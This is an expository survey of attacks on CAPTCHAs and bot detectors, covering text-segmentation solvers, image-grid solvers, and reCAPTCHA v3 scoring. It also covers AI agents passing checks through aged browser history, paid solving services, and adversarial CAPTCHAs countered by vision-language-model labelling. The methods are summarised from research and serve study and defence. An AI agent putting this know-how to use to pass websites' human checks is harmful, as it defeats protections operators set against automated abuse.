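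Many of the attacks succeeded because of careless design. eBay squeezed its digits together so that a program could not see where one ended and the next began, but there were always six digits of about equal width, so a program could simply cut the strip into six equal parts. Decaptcha got 43 per cent of its eBay answers right, which Bursztein and colleagues say would have been impossible without this flaw. Slashdot used dictionary words, so a spellchecker helped raise Decaptcha's precision there from 24 to 35 per cent. Skyrock chose colours that look very different to people but have similar values in the usual digital format, and Decaptcha got past this by converting the picture to another format.

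These attacks taught AI researchers very little. Bursztein and colleagues deliberately chose simple, well-known recognition methods because recognition was never the obstacle for the solver. *The End is Nigh* (Bursztein, Aigrain and colleagues, 2014) mentions an even clearer case outside text, MintEye, which asked visitors to undistort a picture and was broken with 23 lines of code.

Defenders of the win-win argument can reply that schemes like eBay's never met the 2003 definition, because nobody had proved that breaking them would solve a hard problem. This reply saves the argument, but the argument then applies to few of the CAPTCHAs people actually encountered. Even a proof would not have guaranteed a benefit. Anyone who writes a program to pass a test made of six equally wide digits has solved the problem of reading such digits, which is of little use elsewhere. The third premise therefore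 requires a problem broad enough to be worth solving, while a site needs puzzles that a program can generate and grade and that a visitor can answer in seconds.

### Cutting and reading in one step

The 2011 study recommended squeezing characters together while varying their number and size. Google's CAPTCHA already did this and had survived for more than four years. According to the paper's web page, *Text-based captcha strengths and weaknesses*, generalised attacks have since made its design guidelines obsolete.

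The solver that Bursztein, Aigrain and colleagues described in 2014 did not settle on a segmentation before reading. An "r" pressed against an "n" looks much like an "m", and a program that has to cut first must choose between one letter and two before it knows which reading fits the rest of the puzzle. The new solver considered many possible cuts at once:

1. It used bends in the upper and lower outlines of the text to find places where one character might end and another begin.
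2. It treated the area between any two cuts as a possible character if it had a plausible width.
3. It compared each piece with labelled examples and gave it a character and a confidence score.
4. It let the different ways of dividing the whole puzzle vote on the answer, with more weight for those whose pieces scored well.

Chellapilla and Simard had sketched a similar idea ten years earlier, but had no results. One obstacle was computing time, because the number of possible divisions grows exponentially with the length of the text. An early version of the 2014 solver could take nine hours on a 12-letter puzzle. The researchers reduced the average to about six seconds, with some loss of accuracy, by making the solver discard unlikely cuts and read two letters at a time.

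During training, when the solver misread a piece between two characters it had read correctly, a person indicated whether it had cut the text in the wrong place or misidentified the character. This feedback raised accuracy by 6.7 percentage points on average.

| CAPTCHA | Decaptcha, 2011 | Combined solver, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu, 2011 version | 5% | 38.7% |
| CNN | 16% | 51.1% |
| eBay | 43% | 51.4% |
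| Wikipedia | 25% | 28.3% |
| reCAPTCHA, 2011 version | 0% | 22.7% |
| Yahoo | Not tested | 5.3% |

A solver that other researchers had tuned to reCAPTCHA's 2011 version did better on that version than the combined solver, at 40.4 per cent, but could not solve CNN's puzzles. The combined solver handled every scheme in the table with the same settings. (The paper's abstract gives 33.34 per cent for reCAPTCHA, which does not match its detailed results.) A redesign could even help the attacker, as when Baidu changed to hollow letters in 2013 and the solver's success rate rose to 55.2 per cent.

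*A simple generic attack on text captchas* describes another general method, which used image filters related to those in iris recognition. It solved between 5 and 77 per cent of puzzles, depending on the scheme, and the schemes tested included those of Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and Amazon. Each puzzle took less than 15 seconds on average on an ordinary desktop computer.

### Why more distortion did not help

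Sites could respond to better solvers by making the text harder to read, but this often hindered people more than the solvers. *Building Segmentation Based Human-Friendly Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)* (Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues, 2005) already described an arms race in which CAPTCHAs were getting harder for genuine users while attackers improved.

Using more kinds of character reduced people's accuracy more than a machine's. In a 2011 study by Bursztein and colleagues, people solved 98 per cent of puzzles made only of digits, but 82 per cent of those that mixed digits with capital and small letters. The same change reduced a simple classifier's accuracy from 100 to 92 per cent, and only because it had few examples to learn from. The schemes that resisted attack longest were also harder for people. By an optimistic estimate, people solved 72 to 75 per cent of reCAPTCHA's puzzles,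 compared with 95 to 98 per cent of those from Authorize, which Decaptcha broke.

Squeezing letters together eventually failed too, because no spacing reliably distinguished people from the solver. For the 2014 study, Bursztein and colleagues paid online workers to solve 16,000 six-letter puzzles, with spacing that ranged from none to an overlap of seven pixels, and ran their solver on the same range. When the overlap was large enough to bring the solver's success rate close to zero, people solved fewer than 20 per cent of the puzzles.

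Longer puzzles are also harder for people, because their chances of reading each character correctly multiply too. Someone who reads 98 per cent of characters correctly solves 89 per cent of six-character puzzles but only 78 per cent of 12-character ones. In the 2014 study, people needed about 2.6 seconds to get started and nearly one second more for each character, so going from six characters to 12 raises the time from about 8 seconds to 14.

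Von Ahn and colleagues had proposed repetition as a general remedy. If a program passes 10 per cent of the time, making it pass twice in a row cuts its success rate to 1 per cent. By allowing some mistakes, a site can in theory turn any advantage that people have into a nearly perfect test. But the number of rounds needed grows roughly with

1 / (β − η)²,

where β is the success rate of people and η that of the program. If their lead shrinks from 80 percentage points to 10, the site needs about 64 times as many rounds. A small gap is therefore enough for the theorem but useless to a website whose visitors want to open an email account.

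### Solvers that learn from large, small or artificial collections

Deep neural networks removed the need to design a segmentation step. Bursztein and colleagues mention experiments in which these networks matched or beat their own solver. With large training sets, the networks improved so much on some reCAPTCHA puzzles that the researchers thought the networks might have a substantial advantage over people. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues trained a deep network to read whole street numbers in photographs, then applied the same approach to reCAPTCHA's text.

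Distorted-text CAPTCHAs failed once machines could read them, which fits the literal claim of the win-win argument. It gives less support to the hope that CAPTCHAs would drive that progress, because the success on distorted text was a by-product of a network designed for another useful task, reading house numbers.

Someone still had to collect and label the puzzles in a large training set. For the 2011 study, Bursztein and colleagues downloaded 11,000 puzzles from each scheme and paid online workers to label them. A site could make such a collection obsolete by changing its design. George and colleagues (2017) showed that a solver could work with few training examples. Their model learns the shapes of letters and searches for the arrangement that best explains the picture, so it does not need examples of every way letters can overlap.

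Ye and colleagues (2018) used a generative adversarial network to make the training puzzles. As in the VAE-GAN, a second network is trained to tell generated pictures from real ones, which pushes the imitation CAPTCHAs to look like the target site's. The software chooses the text before it draws each puzzle, so nobody has to label it. A solver can be trained on a large set of these artificial puzzles, then fine-tuned on a small number of labelled real ones from the site.

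Von Ahn and colleagues had counted on sites being able to replace a broken test with a new one. Artificial training data weakens this defence because an attacker needs only enough real examples of the new test to imitate it, while the site still has to design one that people can read. Attackers may no longer need to train a solver, since current general-purpose models transcribe distorted text almost perfectly in a benchmark called HLL.

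## Google's reCAPTCHA, from image grids to hidden risk scores

Google bought reCAPTCHA in 2009, when the service still showed distorted words, and introduced version 2 in 2014. Most visitors then only had to tick a box marked "I'm not a robot". A puzzle, usually a grid of photographs, appeared only if something about the visitor's browser or behaviour suggested a program. Version 3 has no visible test and gives the website a score for each visitor. Both changes saved people effort, but they also made the decision depend more on a visitor's browser and behaviour than on the ability to solve a puzzle.

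### What versions 2 and 3 check

A click on the checkbox proves little by itself, since programs can click too. The decision rests on behavioural signals, which are traces of how a visitor acts and what device is used, such as pointer movement, timing and cookies. If these suggest a person, the visitor passes at once. Otherwise the service shows a grid. Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, describe three layouts:

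- Nine separate photographs, from which the visitor picks every one that contains, for example, stairs.
- One photograph cut into 16 squares, from which the visitor picks every square that contains part of a motorcycle.
- Nine photographs, each of which gives way to a new one when the visitor picks it, until none shows the target.

Version 3 works without a puzzle:

1. Code on the page collects signals while the visitor uses it.
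2. Google's software converts the signals into a score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means that the visitor is more likely to be a person.
3. The website's server obtains the score from Google.
4. The website compares the score with a threshold, 0.5 by default, and admits the visitor, blocks them or asks for further proof.

Each website chooses the minimum score a visitor needs to pass. A higher minimum stops more programs but also more people, who may never know they were tested.

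In *Broken Gates*, Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026) searched the landing pages of about 350,000 popular websites for four large bot-detection services and found at least one on 35,786 sites. reCAPTCHA version 3 accounted for 67 per cent of these and version 2 for 25 per cent. The true numbers are higher, because sites often put such tests only on their sign-up and login pages. Google has since moved both versions into Google Cloud Fraud Defense, which keeps the same verification process. In *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era*, Salman and Bicakci (2026) report that some sites still prefer version 2 because it is easy to add and checks visitors openly, while others use it to give visitors with a low version 3 score a second chance.

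reCAPTCHA v3 does not meet von Ahn and colleagues' 2003 definition of a CAPTCHA, because it depends on Google keeping its scoring method secret. It also poses no hard problem in artificial intelligence, so their argument that a CAPTCHA is useful even when broken, because breaking it solves such a problem, does not apply.

### Programs that pass the image grids

In *I Am Robot* (2016), Sivakorn, Polakis and Keromytis attacked reCAPTCHA version 2 using deep-learning services that label images. Salman and Bicakci give the attack's success rate as 70.78 per cent on reCAPTCHA's image challenges and 83.5 per cent on Facebook's. Each reCAPTCHA challenge took about 19 seconds. The checkbox was even easier for a program to pass at the time. *Dazed & Confused* (2023), a study of reCAPTCHA by Searles and colleagues, cites a finding that a program could pass more than 50,000 checkbox tests a day from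 one IP address.

Google then made the image challenges harder. Hossen and colleagues (2021), in *An Object Detection based Solver for Google's Image reCAPTCHA v2*, found that ordinary image classifiers and labelling services now did poorly on them. They noted that suspicious visitors got harder puzzles, and thought some pictures probably contained adversarial perturbations. Their program used an object detector, which draws a box around each bus or bicycle it finds, and worked out which squares of the grid the boxes covered. It passed 83.25 per cent of challenges, taking about 20 seconds on each.

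Plesner and colleagues reported a success rate of 100 per cent on reCAPTCHA's image challenges, compared with 68 to 71 per cent in earlier work. They trained a small YOLO image-recognition model on about 14,000 labelled pictures of 13 kinds of object. For photographs cut into squares, they used a ready-made YOLO model that outlines objects. They tested the program on Google's public demonstration page, usually with 50 to 100 runs per experiment.

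### What "100 per cent" measured

The program's recognition was far from perfect. When it had to name the object in a single picture, its first choice was right 82.4 per cent of the time. If a nine-picture grid required nine correct names, it would get about

0.824⁹ ≈ 17 per cent

of grids right. The real task is easier, because a program looking for bicycles can mistake a bus for a car without consequence. Even so, a program with this classifier could not be expected to answer every grid correctly.

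It did not have to. Plesner and colleagues counted a run as a success if the program eventually got through, however many challenges that took. It also skipped puzzles it could not handle, since the ready-made model recognised only nine of the 13 kinds of object. The earlier figure of 70.78 per cent is a success rate for single challenges. A program that passed 70.78 per cent of challenges and could try four times would get through at least once in

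1 − 0.2922⁴ ≈ 99.3 per cent

of runs, if its attempts were independent. At least part of the apparent improvement from about 70 to 100 per cent therefore comes from counting differently.

The number of challenges per run is more informative.

| Visitor | Mean | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program, no pointer movement | 19.23 | 13 | 91 |
| Program, with pointer movement | 8.38 | 5 | 58 |
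| Program, with pointer movement, browser history and cookies | 2.71 | 2 | 8 |
| Person, with browser history and cookies | 3.50 | 2 | 15 |

The program recognised objects equally well in its three rows, but the average number of challenges fell by a factor of seven because of differences in what the service could observe about the browser and the pointer. The internet address also mattered. When every run came from one address, the program passed about 20 times and then met one puzzle after another until the researchers stopped it after about 200. The 100 per cent figure comes from runs without this problem.

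The comparison with people is weak because it involved only one person. The program needed slightly fewer challenges, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.11). The puzzles also differed, since the person mostly got the grids in which new photographs appear and the program mostly got the other two layouts. The experiment does show that the image grid no longer stops a program with an ordinary vision model, and that the hidden signals determine how much work it takes to pass the grid.

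### A score that follows the browser's history

Early attacks on version 3 focused on pointer movement. Ousat and colleagues cite one in which a program learned to move the pointer as people do and, in a simplified version of the task, got a passing score 97.4 per cent of the time. Another used the score as feedback over months of training and evaded detection in up to 99.6 per cent of attempts.

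Ousat and colleagues found that the state of the browser and the account signed in to it, rather than pointer behaviour, decided whether AI agents passed reCAPTCHA. They sent agents to log in to test websites, varying only this state and keeping the agent and the task the same. For two of the agents, version 3 rejected all 20 attempts when the state was new. When it had built up through ordinary use, at least 18 of 20 attempts succeeded, and the rest failed because the agent made a mistake. The agents had not learned to behave more like people between the two conditions. The experiment does not identify which part of the history mattered, and results may differ on other websites.

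The result from Turnstile, a rival service from the internet company Cloudflare, depended instead on how an agent controlled the browser, and hardly at all on the account. Bot-detection services therefore do not all measure the same "human-like behaviour", and one may flag a visitor that another accepts.

Judging users by their history causes two kinds of error. A person who deletes cookies, uses a new device or avoids Google's services may look like a program. Plesner and colleagues warn that such people could lose access to vital services without knowing why, unless the site offers another test. A program running in a browser with a long record of normal use may also look like a person. Ousat and colleagues think this problem is unavoidable, because attackers can also acquire any sign of trust that ordinary people can easily acquire.

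Some websites don't get these hidden signals because their visitors switch off JavaScript, the browser technology that collects them, to avoid tracking. Those sites have only the puzzle itself to protect them. Help Net Security's *An AI CAPTCHA solver talked itself out of the right answer* (2026) reports that two researchers at Bern University of Applied Sciences tested one such puzzle, in which the visitor turns a circular piece of a photograph until it lines up with the rest. A short script based on decades-old image mathematics solved all ten test puzzles in 0.006 seconds each. The test was small, but with eight possible answers per puzzle, someone guessing would expect to get only one or two right.

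Adding a check on movement is not always enough either. Some commercial slide puzzles analyse how the visitor drags a piece into place. Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026) passed six of these more than 90 per cent of the time in *Attacking Slide Puzzle CAPTCHAs Based on Time and Space Generative Adversarial Networks*.

### The audio alternative

People who cannot see the photographs can ask for an audio recording and type the words or numbers they hear. A program can ask for the recording too, so the test is only as secure as the version that is easier for a program to solve.

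The audio version was often easier to attack. unCaptcha, a program presented in 2017, solved reCAPTCHA's audio challenges with 85.15 per cent accuracy in an average of 5.42 seconds, according to *Dazed & Confused*. Sivakorn and colleagues' program had taken more than three times as long on an image challenge and succeeded less often. Ousat and colleagues point out that ready-made speech recognition has been enough for such audio attacks, so the attacker does not have to train a model on CAPTCHA recordings.

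Google could make the recordings harder to understand, but that would also make the test harder for blind visitors, as it did in 2012. That year, three hackers announced Stiltwalker, a program that solved 99.1 per cent of reCAPTCHA's audio challenges. Hours before the hackers' talk, Google replaced the challenges with recordings that lasted 30 seconds instead of eight and were much harder for both people and programs. Updated versions of Stiltwalker still solved about 60 per cent of the challenges in the two redesigns that followed.

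Plesner and colleagues say that reCAPTCHA limits the number of audio challenges, which slows programs down without making the recordings worse. But the limit also restricts people who have no other way to take the test. Google's help pages acknowledge that reCAPTCHA does not support deafblind users, who cannot use either the image or the audio version. In a 2012 survey by WebAIM, a web accessibility organisation, more than 90 per cent of people who used screen readers found CAPTCHAs very or somewhat difficult.

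Version 3 removes this obstacle for visitors who get a good score. If the score is low and the site falls back on version 2, a blind visitor has to deal with the recording again.

### The time people spend

In *Dazed & Confused*, Searles and colleagues compared how quickly and accurately people and programs solve CAPTCHAs. The figures below for people come from their earlier user study, and those for programs come from published attacks.

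| Test | People | Programs |
|---|---|---|
| Checkbox | 3.1–4.9 seconds, 85% correct | 1.4 seconds, 100% correct |
| Image grid | 16–26 seconds, 81% correct | 17.5 seconds, 85% correct |

The two columns come from separate experiments, so people and programs did not attempt the same puzzles at the same time. The results still rule out the large human advantage that a CAPTCHA needs. On the checkbox, programs were faster and more accurate than people. On the image grid, they were slightly more accurate and about as fast as the quickest people.

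In the later study, Searles and colleagues followed people using reCAPTCHA on a real service for 13 months. These users were faster, averaging 1.85 seconds for the checkbox and 10.4 seconds for an image challenge. Users had to do an image challenge when their signals were not enough for reCAPTCHA to classify them as human.

The researchers estimated that reCAPTCHA had taken about 819 million hours of people's time, worth $6.1 billion in wages. That values an hour at about $7.45, a low wage in many of the countries where people use the service. The total hours are less certain than the time per puzzle, because the total extrapolates from one group of users to reCAPTCHA's whole history.

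Searles and colleagues concluded that the service offers little protection against bots and mainly serves to track users. The evidence on speed and accuracy supports the first claim for the visible puzzles, but it is less relevant to the hidden signals, which stop some programs that could pass the puzzles. The second claim is about Google's purpose, and Google has said that it never uses reCAPTCHA data for personalised advertising. Even so, a service that assesses visitors by their history has to collect that history.

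### Paying someone else to pass

The win-win argument left out the possibility that an attacker pays people to solve CAPTCHAs. The attacker's program forwards each puzzle to a solving service, where a worker solves it. Harder puzzles don't prevent this, because paid workers can solve any puzzle that ordinary people can. The test may correctly establish that a person gave the answer, but that person is the worker rather than the visitor.

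Many CAPTCHA-solving services now combine human workers with software. Ousat and colleagues tested seven of them, running 100 trials for each service on each type of test.

| Test | Services that accepted it | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA version 2 | 7 of 7 | 100% |
| Turnstile | 6 of 7 | 100% |
| hCaptcha, easy puzzles | 2 of 7 | 100% |
| hCaptcha, hard puzzles | 2 of 7 | 58% and 100% |
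| reCAPTCHA version 3 | 7 of 7 | 0–63%, average 23% |

Some services answered reCAPTCHA version 2 in less than ten seconds, which suggests software. Others took 40 seconds or more, which is consistent with using a person or a real browser. Customers cannot tell which method a service uses and do not need to know.

Solving services charged between $0.10 and $5 per 1,000 puzzles. Searles and colleagues found that people took an average of 10.4 seconds to solve an image challenge, so 1,000 would take one person nearly three hours. At $2 per 1,000, a worker would earn less than 70 cents an hour even if they received the full price. This helps explain why services replace workers with software when they can. The low prices also limit an attacker's costs, since an attacker can pay a service instead of spending more to build a solver.

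In *Explaining CAPTCHA*, Rijo (2026) describes the premise of CAPTCHAs as economic. By that standard, a puzzle that costs half a cent or less to solve can still protect something of little value. A spammer who earns a hundredth of a cent per comment loses money on every solved puzzle, but the cost is negligible for a thief trying stolen passwords on bank accounts. Ousat and colleagues cite an analysis of 22 groups that test stolen passwords, in which 65 per cent of attacks used solving services together with household internet connections.

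Version 3 resists these services better because there is no puzzle to forward. It scores the session that produced the signals, and an answer obtained elsewhere carries little of the history that would raise the score. (A token tied to a particular device has a similar advantage.) The resistance is partial because an attacker can choose the best service. Three services never got a score above 0.5, but the best one did 63 per cent of the time.

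### Benchmarks from companies that sell detectors

It is hard to establish how often these services catch AI agents, partly because vendors run many of the tests. The Proof of Human benchmark of October 2026 compares its vendor's own product with competitors. It reports that hCaptcha and Turnstile missed most AI agents, while reCAPTCHA version 3 flagged 72 to 100 per cent of their runs. Each cell of the results covers only 20 runs, so a perfect score in one cell is weak evidence of perfect detection. A detector that catches 86 per cent of runs on average would still catch all 20 about one time in 20.

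*Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* reports a similar test by Roundtable, which sells a detector also called Proof of Human. Roundtable ran simple scripts, browser-automation tools and AI agents on five tasks, such as filling in a sign-up form, for 150 sessions per detector. Its own product came first, catching more than 86 per cent of the bots, followed by reCAPTCHA version 3 and hCaptcha. Turnstile was one of the last two. The lowest detection rate was 33 per cent.

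Roundtable acknowledges that it had not released data that would let others reproduce its results and that it did not measure how often each detector flagged real people. Without that false positive rate, a high detection rate means little, since a detector that flagged everybody would catch every bot. Roundtable also usually counted a session as detected if hCaptcha showed a puzzle, even though many agents declined to attempt it and Roundtable believed most could easily have solved it. It therefore calls hCaptcha's result an upper bound.

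Vendors' claims about version 3 have also varied. In *Proof of Human. Creating the Invisible Turing Test for the Internet*, Roundtable wrote that version 3 fails to detect AI agents in real browsers, which is hard to reconcile with the rates of 72 per cent and above in the October benchmark. Google may have improved the service, or the tests may have used browsers with different histories. Ousat and colleagues found that a difference in browser history alone can change consistent rejection to almost consistent acceptance. A detection rate for version 3 is therefore incomplete unless the tester also describes the browser.

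The results of Ousat and colleagues, who were not testing a product of their own, support part of the October ranking. When they sent standard versions of the agents to their test sites, only one consistently passed version 3, and it ran inside a real user's browser. Several passed Turnstile. hCaptcha (2026) argues that its puzzles still work, in that they slow attacks down, make them more expensive and help detect them. This is a more modest claim than saying the puzzles can tell people from programs. Ousat and colleagues' results give it some support, since only two of the seven solving services offered to solve hCaptcha's puzzles.

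### How much a pass tells the website

A website wants to know how likely it is that a visitor who passed is a person. That depends on how often people pass, how often bots pass, and how many of the visitors are bots to begin with. With p for the share of visitors who are people, h for the rate at which people pass and b for the rate at which bots pass, Bayes' rule gives

P(person | pass) = p·h / (p·h + (1 − p)·b).

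Suppose that 1,000 visitors take the test, half of them bots, and that people pass 95 per cent of the time, so 475 people get through. If bots pass 10 per cent of the time, 50 of them also get through, and the probability that a visitor who passed is a person is 475/525, or about 90 per cent. If bots pass 90 per cent of the time, 450 get through and the probability falls to 475/925, or about 51 per cent, barely higher than the 50 per cent before the test.

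| Share of bots that pass | Visitors who passed and are people | Visitors who failed and are people |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 5% |
| 90% | 51% | 33% |
| 100% | 49% | 100% |

As bots improve, failing the test also becomes weaker evidence that a visitor is a bot. When bots pass 90 per cent of the time, a third of the visitors the website turns away are people, and once bots always pass, as the solving services did on version 2, all of them are.

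A test that stops most bots can still be unreliable where bots are common. Suppose a test stops 90 per cent of bots and lets through 95 per cent of people. If 900 of the 1,000 visitors to a login page are bots, 90 bots and 95 people pass, so a visitor who passes has only a 51 per cent chance of being a person. If half the visitors were bots, that chance would be about 90 per cent.

The true share of bots is uncertain. Lenta.ru reports that the security company Imperva classed more than 53 per cent of the web traffic it observed in 2025 as automated, close to the half assumed in the example. But that figure includes useful programs such as search-engine crawlers, and the share on a particular sign-up page may be very different. Fortune (2026) points out that detection systems count only the automated traffic that identifies itself or matches a known pattern, so they miss agents whose browsing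 looks like a person's. If a website's detector misses many bots, an estimate based on it will be too low, and the website will trust a passed test more than it should.

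## CAPTCHAs perturbed to defeat automated solvers

In an adversarial CAPTCHA, the site perturbs the puzzle to make automated solvers err. People must still be able to pass about as often as before. The perturbation must also work against solvers the site has never seen, because spammers do not share their programs. Finally, it must survive filtering, since a solver can process an image before trying to read it.

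An altered CAPTCHA picture only has to stay recognisable to people, whereas a painting that an artist alters has to stay attractive. In *Adversarial CAPTCHAs*, Shi, Xu and colleagues (2019) therefore look for changes that people can tolerate, even if they can see them.

### Noise that survives a filter

Many filters compare each pixel with its neighbours. A median filter, for example, replaces a pixel with the middle value of the small block around it. If a perturbation raises one pixel from 100 to 140, and the other eight in the block have values of 98, 99, 100, 100, 101, 101, 102 and 103, the middle value of the nine is 101, so the filter almost completely undoes the change. A perturbation that shifts many neighbouring pixels together is harder to filter out, but it is also easier for people to notice.

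Osadchy and colleagues addressed this problem in 2017 with DeepCAPTCHA, which asks visitors to recognise pictures. They called their perturbed pictures "immutable adversarial examples" because the noise was meant to resist removal. According to Zhang and colleagues, Osadchy's team computed the noise against a known image-recognition network, tested whether it could be removed, and ran a study with people. These tests don't show how well the noise would work against an unknown solver, because the site had access to the network it was trying to fool.

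### Why ordinary perturbations fail on text

Shi and colleagues showed that a solver can easily clean up perturbed text. They made four-character puzzles from the handwritten digits in MNIST, and LeNet, a small neural network, solved 95.87 per cent of them. When they perturbed the puzzles with each of four existing methods, LeNet's success rate fell to zero, but it rose again when they filtered the images first.

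| What the method limits or selects | Unfiltered | Smoothed | Smoothed, then reduced to black and white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change to any pixel | 0% | 28.24% | 94.15% |
| Overall size of the change | 0% | 0% | 64.70% |
| Number of changed pixels | 0% | 24.31% | 7.54% |
| The most influential pixels, changed one by one | 0% | 43.36% | 37.71% |

Reducing a picture to black and white works because only the shape of a character matters. If a perturbation lowers a white stroke from 1.0 to 0.8 and raises the black background from 0 to 0.2, a cut-off at 0.5 restores both values exactly. A photograph of a dog would lose much of its useful detail if it were reduced this way.

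A site could account for these filters when it computes the perturbation. Shi and colleagues found that this works for smoothing alone, but that a perturbation strong enough to survive both filters makes the text unreadable to people.

Their alternative was to perturb the picture's frequencies instead of its pixels. A Fourier transform rewrites a picture as a sum of waves. Slow waves carry the broad shape of a character, and fast ones carry its edges and fine detail. The new method works as follows:

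1. It converts the puzzle into frequencies.
2. It uses the solver's gradient to find the fast waves that matter most to the answer, and leaves the slow ones alone.
3. It changes those waves and their neighbours until the solver errs.
4. It converts the result back into a picture.

Changing one frequency component of an image alters the whole image slightly, which shifts the edges of the characters. A filter cannot restore the edges because it has no record of their original positions. People can still read the characters because their broad shapes are intact.

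Without filtering, none of the five solvers solved more than 0.01 per cent of the new puzzles, even when the site had computed the perturbation on a different network. After filtering and conversion to black and white, two older kinds of classifier still scored zero, but the three neural networks regained some accuracy, reaching at most 11.66 per cent (LeNet), 28.88 per cent and 38.52 per cent.

Shi and colleagues fairly conclude that their puzzles are more secure than ordinary ones, but a solver still passes 38.52 per cent of the time, far above the 1 per cent at which Bursztein and colleagues would call a scheme broken. If errors on the four characters are independent, the solver reads about 79 per cent of characters correctly (0.79⁴ ≈ 0.39), compared with 99 per cent on unperturbed puzzles. The solvers had trained only on unperturbed puzzles, so these figures do not measure how well a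 solver could do after training on perturbed ones.

### Unknown solvers, photographs and sound

In Shi and colleagues' experiments with photographs, the results depended greatly on the choice of surrogate. The network ResNet50 solved 63.8 per cent of ordinary image puzzles. Depending on the method, perturbations computed on one surrogate, VGG, reduced this to between 0.1 and 3.1 per cent, while those computed on a smaller network reduced it to between 10.1 and 20.8 per cent. A site that does not know the solver cannot tell which of these results to expect. Shi, Ji and colleagues (2020), in *Text Captcha Is Dead?*, raise the related objection that some earlier adversarial designs needed prior knowledge of the solving model.

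The 2019 study reports that its perturbed CAPTCHAs were about as usable for people as normal ones. However, MNIST digits are clear to begin with. Many real text CAPTCHAs already have warped and crowded letters, so people can tolerate less further change.

aaeCAPTCHA applies the same idea to sound. It perturbs a spoken challenge so that speech-recognition software transcribes the wrong words while a listener hears the right ones. An effective version would be valuable, since reCAPTCHA's recordings have often been easier to attack than its pictures, but only if blind visitors could still understand the challenges.

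### Generating the whole picture

*Defensive Adversarial CAPTCHA* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs no original photograph. The site names a category, such as goldfish, and software creates a new picture that a person should recognise as a goldfish but a classifier should not.

A language model first expands the category into a sentence, such as "A goldfish swims in the bowl", because a single word often led to wrong or unrealistic pictures. A diffusion model then draws the scene. Before the attack begins, CLIP guides the latent code towards the sentence. During the remaining steps, gradients from three known classifiers push the code towards a picture that those classifiers mislabel.

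The site needs no licensed or hand-labelled photographs. Purification would also have to work differently, because a filter normally removes noise to recover the clean picture underneath. Here no clean picture ever existed, and the misleading features can be part of the goldfish or the bowl.

The version with three surrogates misled classifiers outside that group between 95.4 and 99.4 per cent of the time. Du and colleagues write that the rate was above 99 per cent for every combination, but their table includes lower rates. They also tried four defences meant to remove or neutralise perturbations. Their pictures still misled the classifier at least 95.7 per cent of the time, whereas the best rival method's success rate fell to between 53.8 and 82.8 per cent.

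These rates are weaker evidence about unknown solvers than they first appear. In the published procedure, the software shows each intermediate picture to the target classifier and stops as soon as the classifier errs, so it relies on the target's answers even if the target's internals are unknown. If each of ten intermediate pictures had an independent 20 per cent chance of misleading the target, at least one would succeed 89 per cent of the time. A site cannot check its pictures this way against a solver whose answers it cannot see.

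A simpler version, with a single surrogate, tests transfer more strictly. With ResNet50 as the surrogate, Du and colleagues' images misled five other classifiers 79 per cent of the time on average, compared with 63 per cent for the strongest earlier method.

The paper calls its pictures indistinguishable from clean ones but includes no study with people. It measures quality with CLIP, which scores how well a picture matches its description. A study with people matters because a picture that does not show a goldfish would also count as a success against the classifier, even though people would fail it too. The tests also do not include a vision-language model.

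### A solver that learns from perturbed puzzles

An attacker can also collect the perturbed puzzles, label them by hand and train a solver on them, a response that *Robust Text CAPTCHAs Using Adversarial Examples* (2021) considers. The labelling takes work, and the attacker may have to repeat it whenever the site changes its perturbations.

Salman and Bicakci replaced the human labeller with a vision-language model. Their system pairs it with a small detector that Plesner and colleagues had trained on reCAPTCHA pictures. The detector takes about 4 milliseconds per picture, compared with 225 for the language model. If the detector's confidence is high, the system uses its answer. Otherwise it uses the language model's, which happened for 30 per cent of ordinary test pictures.

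The two models make different mistakes. The detector often mistakes motorcycles for bicycles, while the language model tends to miss a crosswalk and name another object in the scene. Across 16 categories, the detector was right 75.5 per cent of the time, the language model 80.5 per cent, and the two together 85.4 per cent.

The language model's answers can also serve as training labels. The published detector had never learned to recognise taxis, but after training on ten taxi pictures labelled this way, about as many as two puzzles contain, it recognised 96 per cent of the taxis in small test sets. It recognised only 48 per cent of boats, which vary more in appearance, after training on the six pictures available. Learning taxis from five pictures made the detector about 7 percentage points worse at the categories it already knew, and learning boats made it about 17 points worse.

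Salman and Bicakci then tested a defence for the site, using PGD to perturb pictures against the detector with a budget of 4/255. The detector's accuracy fell from 83 per cent to zero, but the language model's fell only from 78.7 to 75.0 per cent, because perturbations tuned to a small detector transfer poorly to it.

The attacker could stop using the detector, which would add at most about two seconds to a nine-picture grid. The language model takes about two seconds to process nine pictures, compared with 0.04 seconds for the detector. In a trial on Google's public demonstration page, where the researchers added no perturbations, the combined system took a median of 17 seconds per puzzle.

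The detector also recovered after the researchers retrained it on the perturbed pictures, which the language model had labelled, and on clean copies. For comparison, they repeated the process with true labels.

| Perturbed pictures used | Accuracy with the language model's labels | Accuracy with true labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 442 | 27.8% | 32.6% |
| 897 | 47.8% | 57.4% |
| 1,794 | 57.0% | 66.8% |
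| 4,498 | 62.5% | 69.7% |
| 10,790 | 65.0% | 71.0% |

Most of the recovery came from the first 1,800 pictures, or about 200 puzzles. But accuracy on clean pictures fell in the process, from 83 per cent to 73 per cent with the language model's labels and to 78 per cent with true labels.

The final accuracies of 65 and 71 per cent are for pictures perturbed against the original detector. They show that the solver can learn to read perturbations a site has already used, but not how well it would do if the site computed new ones against the retrained detector.

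### A simulated year of new perturbations

Salman and Bicakci simulated that case over 12 monthly rounds. Each month, the site trained its own copy of the solver's detector and used it to compute new perturbations. The solver then received the new pictures, labeled them and retrained.

In this simulation, the site can reproduce the solver's original model, its training data and its training procedure, but not the labels that the language model assigns. The researchers varied whether the site could reproduce the order in which the solver saw its training pictures. The table gives the detector's accuracy on the new pictures, averaged over the year.

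| Source of the solver's labels | Site can reproduce the training order | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | Yes | 28.4% | 60.1% |
| True labels | No | 52.9% | 64.2% |
| Language model | Yes | 58.2% | 62.3% |
| Language model | No | 58.9% | 62.3% |

In some months the new perturbations cut the detector's accuracy almost to zero, but retraining restored much of it. Even before retraining, sending uncertain pictures to the language model raised the accuracy of the solver with machine-made labels from 58.2 to 70.2 per cent.

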